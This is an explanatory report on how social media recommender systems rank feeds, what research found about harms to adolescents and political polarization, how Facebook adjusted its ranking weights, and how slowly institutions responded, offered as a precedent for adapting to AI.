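# Social media regulation as a test of whether institutions can adapt to AI in time

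## The episode and how to judge whether a response came in time

Social media platforms are online services where people publish text, pictures and video for one another. The largest include Facebook, YouTube, Instagram and TikTok. Since about 2010, the companies that run them have increasingly used recommender systems to choose what each person sees. A recommender system is software that selects and orders posts, usually by predicting how that person will react. More than 4.9 billion people used social media in 2023, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Demystifying Social Media Algorithms*. Complaints of harm grew with the audience, and companies, researchers, schools, courts, legislatures and regulators all responded, at very different speeds.

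They were attempting institutional adaptation, which means changing laws, courts, regulators, companies, schools or social norms to deal with a problem a technology has created. How well it went now matters to the argument about artificial intelligence. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) expect a long chain of steps between a new AI capability and its effects on society, which would give institutions many chances to intervene. In *When Move Fast and Break Things Breaks People*, the campaign group Digital Citizens Alliance says regulators struggled to keep pace with social media and sees the same thing happening with AI.

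### How software ranks a feed

The first generation of feeds put the newest posts at the top. That order is easy to build and for users to understand, as Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?* explains, but it works badly once people follow more accounts than they have time to read. By 2016, before Instagram began to rank posts, its users were missing 70 per cent of the posts in their feeds, according to company figures in Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023).

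Most platforms moved to engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by predicted clicks, comments, shares or viewing time. When someone opens the app, the software first narrows the available posts to a few hundred candidates. A machine-learned model then estimates how likely the person is to engage with each one, for example by liking, commenting on or sharing it, based on how similar people behaved towards similar posts. These estimates rely mainly on past behaviour. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos watched or skipped. The software then combines the estimates for each post into one number and sorts the posts by it, with some adjustments, such as preventing one poster from filling the screen.

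In its simplest form the number is a weighted sum:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + …

The formula has one term for each reaction the company chooses to count. The model supplies the probabilities, and people at the company decide what the feed will favour by setting the weights.

A hypothetical user has two posts waiting: a friend's holiday photo and a neighbour's complaint about parking. A like has a weight of 1.

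| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment counts 2 | Score if a comment counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Parking complaint | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.35 |

The photo ranks first when a comment is worth two likes, but the complaint ranks first when a comment is worth five, even though the posts and the user's tastes haven't changed. The order flips once the comment weight passes 3, because the photo's lead in the probability of a like (0.15) is three times the complaint's lead in the probability of a comment (0.05). Facebook has made this kind of change to its own weights. Real probabilities are much lower than those in the table. On most platforms people engage with fewer than 1 in 100 recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over 5 in 100. But dividing every probability in the table by twenty would not change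 the order.

The effect of such a change across a whole platform is harder to predict, since each person who sees a post may pass it on. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network and then lowered the chance that each user would notice it. Lowering that chance by 10 per cent made almost no difference to how far the post travelled, but lowering it by 20 per cent shrank its audience tenfold. The exact figures are specific to his simplified model, but engineers and legislators face the same difficulty in predicting the result when they adjust a feed.

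Companies have larger aims than collecting comments, such as earning advertising revenue and keeping customers from year to year, but software can't use those aims to choose which post to show in the next second. It can use clicks and pauses, which it can record for every post. Engagement therefore became the common target despite its known faults, and platforms that look quite different work in similar ways. When Twitter published its code on 31 March 2023, Narayanan (2023), in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, found a standard engagement-prediction algorithm like those most major platforms use.

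### How ranked feeds spread, and the complaints that followed

Social media audiences grew on a different schedule from ranking. According to *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* (2025), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, the early social network MySpace had 1 million monthly users in 2004, Facebook had 1 billion in 2012, and over half the world's population was on social media by 2024. Growth could be very quick even in the early days. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Instagram reached a million users within two and a half months in 2010, when the app ran only on iPhones.

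Platforms adopted ranking in stages. In 2010 Facebook ordered its feed with EdgeRank, a hand-written formula that favoured recent posts, posts from people the user often interacted with, and kinds of post, such as photos, that engineers expected to do well. Machine learning soon replaced it. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by the likelihood of a click, which encouraged misleading and sexualised thumbnails. It then switched to expected watch time. Twitter introduced a ranked feed in 2016. In the same year the Chinese company ByteDance launched TikTok, where recommendation is almost the whole product. What appears on its main page depends far more on a user's past viewing than on whom the user follows. Narayanan observed that by 2023 Instagram and Facebook were moving in TikTok's direction.

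The complaints fall into five classes, and ranking plays a different part in each. Complaints about minors include bullying, compulsive use and damage to mental health. They concern both what children see and the features that keep them looking. The complaint about political division is the one aimed most directly at the scoring formula, on the theory that posts that provoke people also draw comments. *What is algorithmic amplification and why should we care?* weighs division and compulsive phone use against the feeds' usefulness for finding relevant information. Incitement is a more serious version of the complaint about division. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay collection *Algorithmic Amplification and Society*, Jonathan Stray, Ravi Iyer and Helena Puig Larrauri argue that a platform's design can escalate conflict and that companies could do more to discourage violence.

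Fraud covers scam advertisements and impersonation. The software involved is often the system that places advertisements, which is also designed to get clicks. Narayanan uses this to explain why pictures of earwax and toenail fungus appear beside news articles. If one viewer in a thousand clicks, the system records a success, and it doesn't measure how many others left the page in response. A convincing scam could benefit for the same reason. Privacy complaints concern the behavioural record itself, which companies would hold even if they used it only for advertising.

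Some of these harms affect individuals, and researchers can in principle count the people affected. Others affect a whole society, such as a weaker press or more bitter politics, and they reach people who have never opened the app. The two kinds need different evidence, which affects how soon anyone can say that a response has worked.

### Four dates for every response

Governments tend to report what they have done, which is easily mistaken for what they have achieved. In *Listening · Learning · Leading*, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese (2015) separates the two with a causal chain. A regulator first acts, by writing rules, inspecting firms or imposing penalties. Firms may then change their behaviour. Only if they do can conditions improve, often in steps, such as less air pollution, then fewer cases of asthma, then better public health. A count of new laws measures the first stage, regulatory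 activity, and a count of firms that obey them measures the second, compliance, so neither shows that anyone is better off.

Four dates track the response to any social media harm. The first is the date of the earliest credible public warning, and any delay is measured from it. A credible warning is a published claim that rests on evidence or inside knowledge and is specific enough to act on. Research that a company keeps to itself does not count, though a leak of it may if nobody outside the company has already given such a warning. The second date is that of the binding rule, which can be a statute, regulation, court order or court-enforceable settlement. Legislatures often pass a law well before its duties begin, so a fair account gives both dates. The third is when platform behaviour changes, meaning that the product people use is different, not just that the company has announced a change.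 The fourth is when the harm itself measurably falls.

Response lag is the time from that first warning to any of the later stages. A single harm therefore has three lags, one or more of which may not have ended yet. The stages do not always come in this order. A company may change its product before any law requires it, and people may drop a habit without help from the law or the company.

Companies can comply fully with a rule without reducing the problem it was meant to solve. In the example of the photo and the parking complaint, suppose a law forbids platforms to give comments any weight. The company obeys, and the photo ranks first, 0.20 to 0.05. The company then starts to count the chance that a user lingers over a post, at the same weight as a like, and its model puts that chance at 0.10 for the photo and 0.30 for the complaint. The complaint ranks first again, 0.35 to 0.30, and the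 company has broken no rule. Coglianese warns that even perfect compliance may not change the outcome if the regulator has misread the causes of a problem, or if firms can adapt within the rules and keep contributing to it. Such a rule can still make people feel safer. His example is the identity check at airports, which a would-be terrorist can pass with false papers. A law that reassures parents has had an effect, but that effect should be measured separately from any fall in harm.

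The fourth date is the hardest to fill in. Platforms usually test a change by showing it to a random sample of users and comparing them with everyone else. This works well for measuring clicks over a few weeks, but as Narayanan points out, it cannot detect damage to a country's politics, because both groups live in that country. Governments are often no better equipped. Fewer than half of OECD members build clear benchmarks and performance indicators into new rules, according to the OECD's *Regulating for effectiveness*, so the data that would show whether a rule worked may never exist. A blank in the last column therefore reflects missing records and is not evidence that the rule failed or succeeded.

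An improvement that follows a new law may have other causes. In The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014), Coglianese cautions that it takes careful research to pinpoint the effects of particular regulatory procedures, and the same is true of a rule about social media feeds. Teenagers might sleep better after such a rule because of the rule itself, because their schools took away their phones, or because social media fashions changed. The size of an improvement also has to be judged against the difficulty of the problem. Coglianese would think little of a 10 per cent reduction in a simple problem with a known fix, such as lead additives in petrol, but the same reduction in car accidents could be a considerable achievement. Most social media harms, like car accidents, seem to lack a simple fix.

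### Why the choice of dates decides the verdict

In this invented example, a platform launches a feature in year 0. Outside researchers publish a credible warning in year 3. In year 8 an employee leaks the company's research, which supports the warning. A law follows in year 10, the company changes the product in year 12, and in year 15 a good study finds that the harm has fallen. The entries below are delays in years.

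| Clock starts at | To the binding rule | To the changed product | To the measured fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch (year 0) | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| First credible warning (year 3) | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| Leak (year 8) | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The same response can be correctly counted as taking anywhere from two to fifteen years, depending on which events mark its start and end. A minister defending the law will probably count from the scandal to the vote, while a campaigner will count from the launch to the day the harm decreased.

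There are reasons to measure institutions' response time from the warning. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the social effects of powerful technologies emerge from complicated interactions between people and the technology, and can seldom be predicted from the logic of the technology alone. If so, measuring from launch holds institutions responsible for years when nobody could have known what to fix, while starting at the scandal ignores the time they had to act on the warning. Still, harm can begin before the warning, and for the people affected, the time since launch is what matters.

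Whether a response took too many years also depends on what it had to be in time for. For harms to minors, a natural measure is the length of a childhood. A child who was 11 when the researchers published was 18 when the law arrived and 20 when the product changed. By that measure, the institutions in this example acted too late for a whole cohort, even though seven years might be a respectable pace for a difficult statute. For incitement before an election or a massacre, a response may be useful only within days. Delay can increase the harm and also make it harder to remedy, because a practice that a billion people have built into their routines is harder to change than one with a million users.

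A quick rule that fails, or that does new damage, has to count as a failure to adapt. Suppose a legislature had responded to the first complaints about ranking by ordering every platform back to newest-first feeds. The lag to a binding rule would have been short, but Narayanan thinks the remedy is mistaken because it treats all ranking as if it were ranking for engagement. Newest-first feeds also favour accounts that already have large audiences, and users would again face more posts than most of them could get through. In *Some Ways Forward*, the legal scholar Ashutosh Bhagwat (2025) borrows the medical maxim "first, do no harm", arguing that social media is too new and changes too quickly for regulators to predict with confidence what a rule will do. However, the existing harm continues while regulators wait to be sure.

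Coglianese draws a different lesson from the same uncertainty. In an interview in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Excellence in a Dynamic World* (2026), he complains that legislators, regulators and the public tend to assume that adopting a rule will solve the problem. He also dislikes the popular term "guardrails", because a guardrail is fixed and suits a road whose course is already known. For a technology that keeps changing, he prefers a leash, held by someone who watches and can pull. On his view, the regulator's work begins when a law passes, and a later law that someone has the staff and power to revise deserves more credit than an early one that no one can revise.

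## What researchers found about harm, and when

Whether institutions acted late depends on what they could have known, and when. Some harms were plain early on, because teenagers can report that someone has bullied them, sent them sexual messages or threatened to publish intimate pictures of them. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) say they know of no researcher who disputes that millions of adolescents have these experiences every year. It was much harder to find out whether ordinary use of social media makes young people depressed, or whether ranked feeds make politics more hostile. Good experiments on either question date only from about 2020.

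### The first correlations

The depression claim reached a wide public in 2017, when the American psychologist Jean Twenge asked in *The Atlantic* whether smartphones had destroyed a generation. Surveys had shown young Americans' mental health getting worse since about 2010, just as smartphones and social media spread. Twenge relied on published data and named a specific cause, so 2017 is a reasonable date for the first credible public warning about depression, although the timing alone doesn't prove that smartphones or social media caused the decline.

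Twenge and her colleague W. Keith Campbell later found that teenagers who spent five or more hours a day on screens were twice as likely to have attempted suicide as those who spent an hour or less, according to the review *The Effects of Smartphones on Well-Being* (2020).

In January 2019 the Oxford psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski published a study that appeared to rebut claims of harm. They analysed three large surveys from Britain and the United States, covering more than 300,000 people between 2007 and 2016, and found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in teenagers' well-being. Przybylski noted in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing* (2019) that eating potatoes had a similar association with well-being. The association for being bullied was more than four times as strong as for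 technology use.

Orben and Przybylski's method also helped explain why other researchers kept disagreeing. Anyone who analyses such a survey has to decide which questions measure technology use, which measure well-being and which background factors to allow for. They counted more than 600 million possible combinations in their three datasets and ran a large sample of them. Some analyses produced a positive association, some a negative one and some none, so a researcher could have reached almost any conclusion by picking one analysis.

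A doubled risk and 0.4 per cent of the variation can describe the same population. Suppose one teenager in ten is a heavy user, and 10 per cent of heavy users are depressed, against 5 per cent of everyone else. Heavy users then have twice the risk, but heavy use accounts for only about 0.4 per cent of the variation in depression, because most heavy users are not depressed and most of the depressed teenagers come from the larger group. Much of the later dispute has been between people who cite the relative risk and people who cite the share of variation.

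Neither number establishes cause and effect. Orben and Przybylski also measured only the total time teenagers spent using technology of all kinds. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre asked whether a few hours of schoolwork on a computer during the day should count the same as the same amount of time spent scrolling through posts at ten at night.

### From correlation to cause

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues published the first large experiment, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, in 2020. They recruited 1,661 Facebook users and paid a random group of them to leave the platform for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Allcott and Gentzkow (2025), in *Could a social media detox improve our well-being*, recall that those who left became less informed about the news and less politically polarised, but also happier, less anxious and less depressed. Their index of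 well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average, and in a bell-shaped distribution about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of it.) The participants were not typical users, since they had to be willing to give up Facebook for about a hundred dollars, and they knew that they had quit.

An experiment of this kind also removes one person from a network that everyone else still uses. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) studied whole communities instead, using Facebook's staged opening to American colleges between February 2004 and September 2006. It matched Facebook's arrival dates at 775 colleges to seventeen waves of a national student health survey, then compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over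 the same period at colleges still waiting for it. This comparison cancels out anything that affected all students at once, such as a recession, and any fixed difference between colleges. The remaining difference is the effect of Facebook, provided that mental health in the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel.

Poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived. Braghieri and his co-authors equate this to 27 students in every 100 having depression instead of 25. The effect was larger for students who might expect to compare badly with their peers, such as those who lived off campus, and the researchers think the harm came mainly from students comparing themselves with others. Under what they call relatively strong assumptions, Facebook's arrival could account for about 24 per cent of the increase in severe depression among college students over two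 decades.

*thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, criticises the poor methods behind much of the research that makes headlines, but names this study as one of the few that might support causal claims. However, the Facebook of 2004 had no news feed, so no recommender system chose what students saw. If profiles and party photographs were enough to make students feel worse, a law aimed only at engagement-based ranking would have missed at least one cause. The result also can't show how much harm later products with ranked feeds do.

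### Two official readings in 2023

American public bodies then drew different conclusions from much the same research. In 2023 the US Surgeon General, the federal government's leading spokesman on public health, warned that heavy and problematic use posed a "profound risk" to young people's mental health. That December a committee appointed by the National Academies, which advise the government on science, released a more cautious review, *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024). The review concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media causes changes in adolescent health at the population level, and that broad restrictions on young people's access were neither practical nor desirable.

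The committee accepted that social media harms some adolescents, and listed lost sleep, distraction and damaging comparisons with others among the risks. It also recognized benefits, though these could come alongside harms. Among gay, lesbian and transgender teenagers, for example, use was associated with fewer depressive symptoms but more bullying. Most of the research had surveyed people only once, so researchers could seldom tell whether unhappy teenagers had turned to social media or social media had made them unhappy. At the end of 2023, a legislator could have found official support for either acting or waiting.

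### What happens when people cut back

In April 2025, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues published the largest experiment on mood, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. Working with Meta, which owns both platforms, they recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US presidential election. They paid a random 27 per cent to deactivate their accounts for six weeks. The rest deactivated for only one week, so the groups differed mainly in how long they stayed away. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations in the Facebook group and 0.041 in the Instagram group.

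The effects were about as large as if 4 people in every 100 had said they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes" and the other 96 had not changed their answers. The average psychological treatment, such as a course of mindfulness, has about five times the effect. The Instagram result was also less certain than the Facebook one, and it missed the team's threshold for statistical significance after they adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. People spent most of the time they saved by leaving Facebook, and all of the time they saved by leaving Instagram, on other phone apps. The experiment therefore measured the effect of swapping one app for another, and putting the phone away might have a larger effect.

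The psychologist Christopher Ferguson, a long-standing sceptic, told Reason (2025) that the six weeks before a presidential election show very little about everyday use, and that the study did not support the idea that cutting back helps mental health. Fewer than 1 per cent of the people invited completed the study, which limits how far the result applies. The election is less of a problem than it looks, since the effects were no larger for people who followed politics closely.

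Reviewers who pool many smaller trials estimate larger effects. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, combined 32 trials with 5,544 participants. Haidt and Rausch quote their estimates as improvements of 0.19 standard deviations for depression and 0.28 for anxiety. The 2026 preprint *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* pooled 35 studies with 7,160 participants and estimated an improvement in depressive symptoms of 0.22, with a plausible range from 0.12 to 0.32. Results varied widely between trials. Most trials lasted one to three weeks and recruited college-age participants, who knew which group they were in.

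Ferguson's own pooled estimate was 0.088, with a range that included zero. Other researchers re-analysed his studies and found that breaks of less than a week made people feel worse, perhaps as a kind of withdrawal, while longer ones made them feel better. Splitting data after seeing the first result can easily produce false patterns, but the 2026 preprint provides some support for this split. Its test for duration was planned in advance, and it also found larger effects on depression in longer trials.

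*Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments in which Abigail Bradley, Andrea Howard and their colleagues at Carleton University asked more than 870 young adults to limit their social media use to 30 or 60 minutes a day. In the first three experiments, the researchers checked compliance with weekly screenshots of each phone's usage record. People who had been spending nearly three hours a day on social media cut their use by only 12 to 29 minutes, most broke the limit, and their mental health did not improve. These results don't show what a larger reduction would do, but they suggest that advising people to use social media less, which costs governments and companies almost nothing, won't achieve much.

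Evidence about adolescents still comes mostly from observational studies. A five-year study of more than 11,000 young Americans, reported by Dolan (2026) in *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*, found that compulsive use and depressive symptoms can reinforce each other in mid-adolescence, particularly among girls. It found no such cycle for anxiety. Psychiatric News' *Reduced Social Media Use Improves Well-Being in High-Risk Young Adults* (2026) describes 2,358 heavy users aged 18 to 24 who had depression, anxiety, distress and sleep problems all at once. A year later, 57 per cent of those who cut back no longer had all four problems, against 49 per cent of those who did not, though the article cautions that some may have cut back because they were already feeling better.

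### Haidt and his critics

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, turned the warning into a campaign with his book *The Anxious Generation* (2024). The psychologist Candice Odgers reviewed it for *Nature*, and journalists have since cited her review as the main rebuttal. Haidt and his research partner, Rausch, now ask separately whether social media is safe for a teenager who uses it today and whether its spread caused much of the rise in mental illness during the 2010s, two questions that had often been conflated.

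Odgers argued that young people who already have mental health problems use the platforms more, or use them differently. Haidt and Rausch answer that the three studies she cited do not show causation running only in that direction. They point to a large American cohort in which increases in use predicted later depression, while earlier disorders did not predict later use. Critics cite other cohorts. Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026) presents two of them as proof that the panic is unfounded, and Ferguson's *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn't Improve Mental Health* (2026) puts the predictive value of time spent at basically zero once researchers control for personality, family and school. If depression and compulsive use feed each other, as the five-year study suggests, then unhappy teenagers are drawn to the platforms, as Odgers argues, and the platforms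 can also make them worse, as Haidt does.

They also disagree about whether an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation is small. Haidt and Rausch take a well-being scale with an average score of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which a score below 41 indicates probable depression. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7.7 per cent of people fall below 41. Raising everyone's score by 0.22 standard deviations, or about one and a half points, would reduce that to 5 per cent, about a third fewer cases. The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that people close to the threshold gain as much as everyone else, and that an effect measured over a few weeks in young adults would last and would apply to teenagers.

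Haidt's case is weaker on the historical question. Chapter 2 of the World Happiness Report (2026) finds that young people use social media in similar ways in all countries, but the large falls in their well-being are concentrated in the English-speaking world and Western Europe. Social media use is more closely tied to unhappiness in those countries, but the difference is too small to account for the falls. For girls in Britain and Ireland, moving from a weak to a strong sense of belonging at school is associated with four times the gain in life satisfaction of moving from heavy to light social media use. These figures support Odgers's most practical objection, that blaming social media may distract governments from the other causes of teenage distress.

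Haidt and Rausch reply that studies of individuals miss most of what happened. Once a whole class has moved its social life online, a girl who quits alone loses touch with her friends, and one who never joined still finds that nobody is meeting in person. Felton (2026) likewise criticizes the trials in general for testing what happens when one person leaves, when critics of social media are worried about what happened when a generation joined. An experiment by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues gives some idea of the difference. American college students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for a month, or $47 for Instagram. When the researchers asked about a month in which most other students would also quit, students would, on average, have paid for it to happen.

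Part of the dispute is about how to act under uncertainty, and more data might not settle it. Haidt and Rausch ask readers to apply the standard of a civil trial, in which the more probable account wins, because they think that if a restriction proved mistaken, children would have lost little by waiting until 16. The National Academies committee thought young people would lose more than that, especially teenagers who find support online that they lack at home. On current evidence, Haidt and Rausch have a good case that heavy use is unsafe for a substantial minority, but a much weaker one that social media drove the trends of the 2010s. They concede that their evidence does not prove the second claim, though they think it is highly plausible.

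### What ranking does to political attitudes

The partnership with Meta that produced the 2025 study of mood was set up mainly to study politics and published its first results in July 2023. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues recruited more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram and gave a random group of them a newest-first feed for three months around the 2020 election. Those users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less abusive language. Their political attitudes and their feelings about the other party did not measurably change. Companion experiments on Facebook that removed reshared posts or cut material from like-minded sources by about a third also produced no measurable change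 in either.

The timing of the experiment weakens it as a defense of the platforms. Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election that changed its ranking. They estimated that the share of untrustworthy sources in the news people viewed fell by roughly a quarter during the experiment. Guess and his colleagues had therefore compared a newest-first feed with a version of Facebook's algorithm that was stricter than usual. Three months was also a short time to undo habits and opinions that users had formed over years.

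Later researchers worked without the company's help. In February 2023 Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users to judge both the posts the platform's algorithm had picked for them and the posts they would have seen in a newest-first feed. They reported in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) that 62 per cent of the political posts the algorithm picked expressed anger, against 52 per cent in the newest-first feed, and 46 per cent expressed hostility to the other side, against 38 per cent. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked. This is direct evidence for the old complaint that ranking by engagement favours provocation, but the study covered only what people saw and how they felt straight afterwards, not any lasting change.

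*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the amount of partisan hostility in a feed changes how users feel about the opposing party. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed. A language model scored each post for partisan hostility and anti-democratic attitudes, and the extension moved high-scoring posts up or down. After ten days, warmth towards the opposing party had fallen by about 2 points on a 100-point scale among users who saw more hostility, and risen by about 2 points among those who saw less. The researchers compare this to roughly three years of change in the United States. Nobody has yet shown how long the effect lasts.

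An experiment on X's algorithm may explain why the Meta studies found so little. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 American users to either the ranked or the newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the newest-first feed to the ranked one became somewhat more conservative in their policy priorities and their views on current events. Users who moved in the opposite direction did not shift back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept seeing those accounts after it was turned off. Guess and his colleagues had tested only the removal of ranking, so they would not have detected an effect that persisted after ranking was removed. A rule that lets users switch off ranking could achieve less than expected for the same reason.

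### Why the answers came slowly

Only the platforms held complete records of what people saw, and only they could change a feed for everyone. The National Academies committee complained of the companies' extremely tight control over their data and algorithms, but accepted that some of their reluctance to share was legitimate, because the records could be used for surveillance or blackmail. Its members said in the Los Angeles Times' *Science doesn't yet support broad restrictions on teens' access to social media* (2023) that researchers could not answer many questions without the companies' explicit cooperation. The companies also did their own research, which outsiders saw only through leaks and lawsuits.

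Meta's partnership with outside academics shows what cooperation could achieve. The academics took no pay, had the final say over the analysis and text, and could publish whatever they found, but Meta decided whether there would be a study at all. In *Independence by permission* (2023), Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the results trustworthy but advised against using the arrangement as a model. Browser extensions like Piccardi's don't need a company's permission, but they don't reach the phone apps where most people scroll. The European Union has since created a legal right of access. Elsewhere, researchers still depend largely on such workarounds or on a company's goodwill.

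Linda Charmaraman, who directs a youth and media laboratory at Wellesley College, told the Los Angeles Times that researchers and policymakers were constantly trying to catch up with new features and habits. The delay between collecting data and publishing results made catching up harder.

| Subject of the study | Period studied | Year published |
|---|---|---|
| Screen use and well-being in three surveys | 2007–2016 | 2019 |
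| Leaving Facebook before the midterms | 2018 | 2020 |
| Facebook's arrival at colleges | 2004–2006 | 2022 |
| Newest-first feeds on Facebook and Instagram | 2020 | 2023 |
| Mood after leaving Facebook or Instagram | 2020 | 2025 |
| Cutting back among high-risk young adults | 2013–2021 | 2026 |
| X's ranked feed | 2023 | 2026 |

The data behind the 0.4 per cent figure end in 2016, the year TikTok launched. By the time the mood experiment was published, Meta had reduced political content in its feeds, and someone who was 13 during the experiment was 17 or 18. Part of the delay comes from the time careful research takes, and better access to data would not remove that part.

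Averages can also hide serious harm to a minority of users. An average decline of 0.06 standard deviations could mean that every user felt very slightly worse, or that 6 users in every 100 got worse by a full standard deviation and the other 94 were unaffected. The second case is a serious public health problem, but a researcher who looks only at the average can't tell it from the first. Benefits to some users can also cancel out harm to others, which the National Academies committee suspected was behind many of the small associations in the literature. Separating the groups takes very large samples or detailed records of what each person saw, and for most of the period only the platforms had both.

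Another obstacle was that the large experiments recruited adults. The participants in Burnell's 32 trials were 23 years old on average, while Orben and other researchers had found signs that girls are most sensitive to social media between 11 and 13 and boys at 14 and 15. Legislators who wanted to protect 12-year-olds had to extrapolate from adults. Most research on the effects of social media has also used samples from the United States and Western Europe, according to *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025).

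## How the platforms tried to correct themselves

The companies could act on their own data without waiting for outside researchers or a legislature. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, is the best-documented case of a platform trying to correct itself, because leaked documents record what its staff knew and what its executives decided.

### The 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. He cited research that such interactions were better for people than passively watching videos, and said he expected users to spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports from the leaked documents that staff had a second reason for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had declined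 through 2017, and the company feared that users might eventually leave.

Facebook gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30. A comment needed only about five different words to count as significant, according to the broadcaster KEYT. Facebook then multiplied the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. With a comment weight of 30, the parking complaint in the earlier example would outscore the holiday photo by 1.85 to 0.50.

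The change did much of what the company wanted. People spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved in tests. But people also comment on things that make them angry. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were now the ones that spread. BuzzFeed had lost traffic, so it had a reason to complain, but political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80 per cent. Outsiders could see part of this by early 2019, when Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* reported that the tracking company NewsWhip had found that divisive topics and angry reactions dominated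 engagement.

The feed experiments of 2020 could not have detected this effect because they changed what individual users saw, while parties and publishers were still writing for everyone else's unchanged feeds.

### Which fixes the company adopted

Facebook's data scientists proposed several fixes, including no longer boosting posts that the software predicted people would share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. This change reduced false content in early tests, and in spring 2020 Facebook removed the boost for posts about health and civic matters. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change. According to her memo, he was willing to test it but not to launch it if it meant a "material tradeoff" with the company's measure of interactions.

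Facebook took three years to stop rewarding posts for angry emoji reactions. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, found that from 2017 every emoji reaction counted as much as five likes, although an employee had warned that this could favour controversial posts and spam. The company cut the weight to four in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and abuse, but executives rejected proposals to give anger a lower weight than other emotions. Some employees made a respectable argument on the executives' side at the time, that anger also drives protest against corrupt governments.

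In September 2020 Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction in its feed ranking to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and were just as active as before. At least in this case, the company had tolerated the harm for years to avoid a drop in activity that did not happen.

Other safeguards failed for technical reasons. Facebook could halve the score of a post it judged harmful, which was enough to push down an ordinary post with a score of a few hundred. In 2019 a data scientist found that a few posts had scores as high as a billion, so they stayed at the top even after the penalty.

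### Myanmar

Facebook had much earlier warnings about Myanmar, where it was the internet for most users. In November 2013 Aela Callan, an Australian film-maker, met a Facebook vice-president to warn him about hate speech against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Activists and researchers repeated the warning over the next two years, including in two talks at the company's headquarters, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). In July 2014 the government briefly blocked the site after a false rumour on Facebook and elsewhere set off a riot that killed two people. Facebook had one Burmese-speaking reviewer that year and about four in 2015, when 7.3 million people there used it.

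An army campaign that began in August 2017 drove some 700,000 Rohingya out of Myanmar. Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018) reported that the chairman of a UN fact-finding mission said the following March that social media had played a "determining role". In April, Mark Zuckerberg promised the US Senate that Facebook would hire dozens more Burmese speakers, but in August Reuters still found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya or other Muslims. Later that month, the UN mission published its findings and called Facebook's response "slow and ineffective". Facebook banned the army's commander-in-chief the same day, according to CyberScoop.

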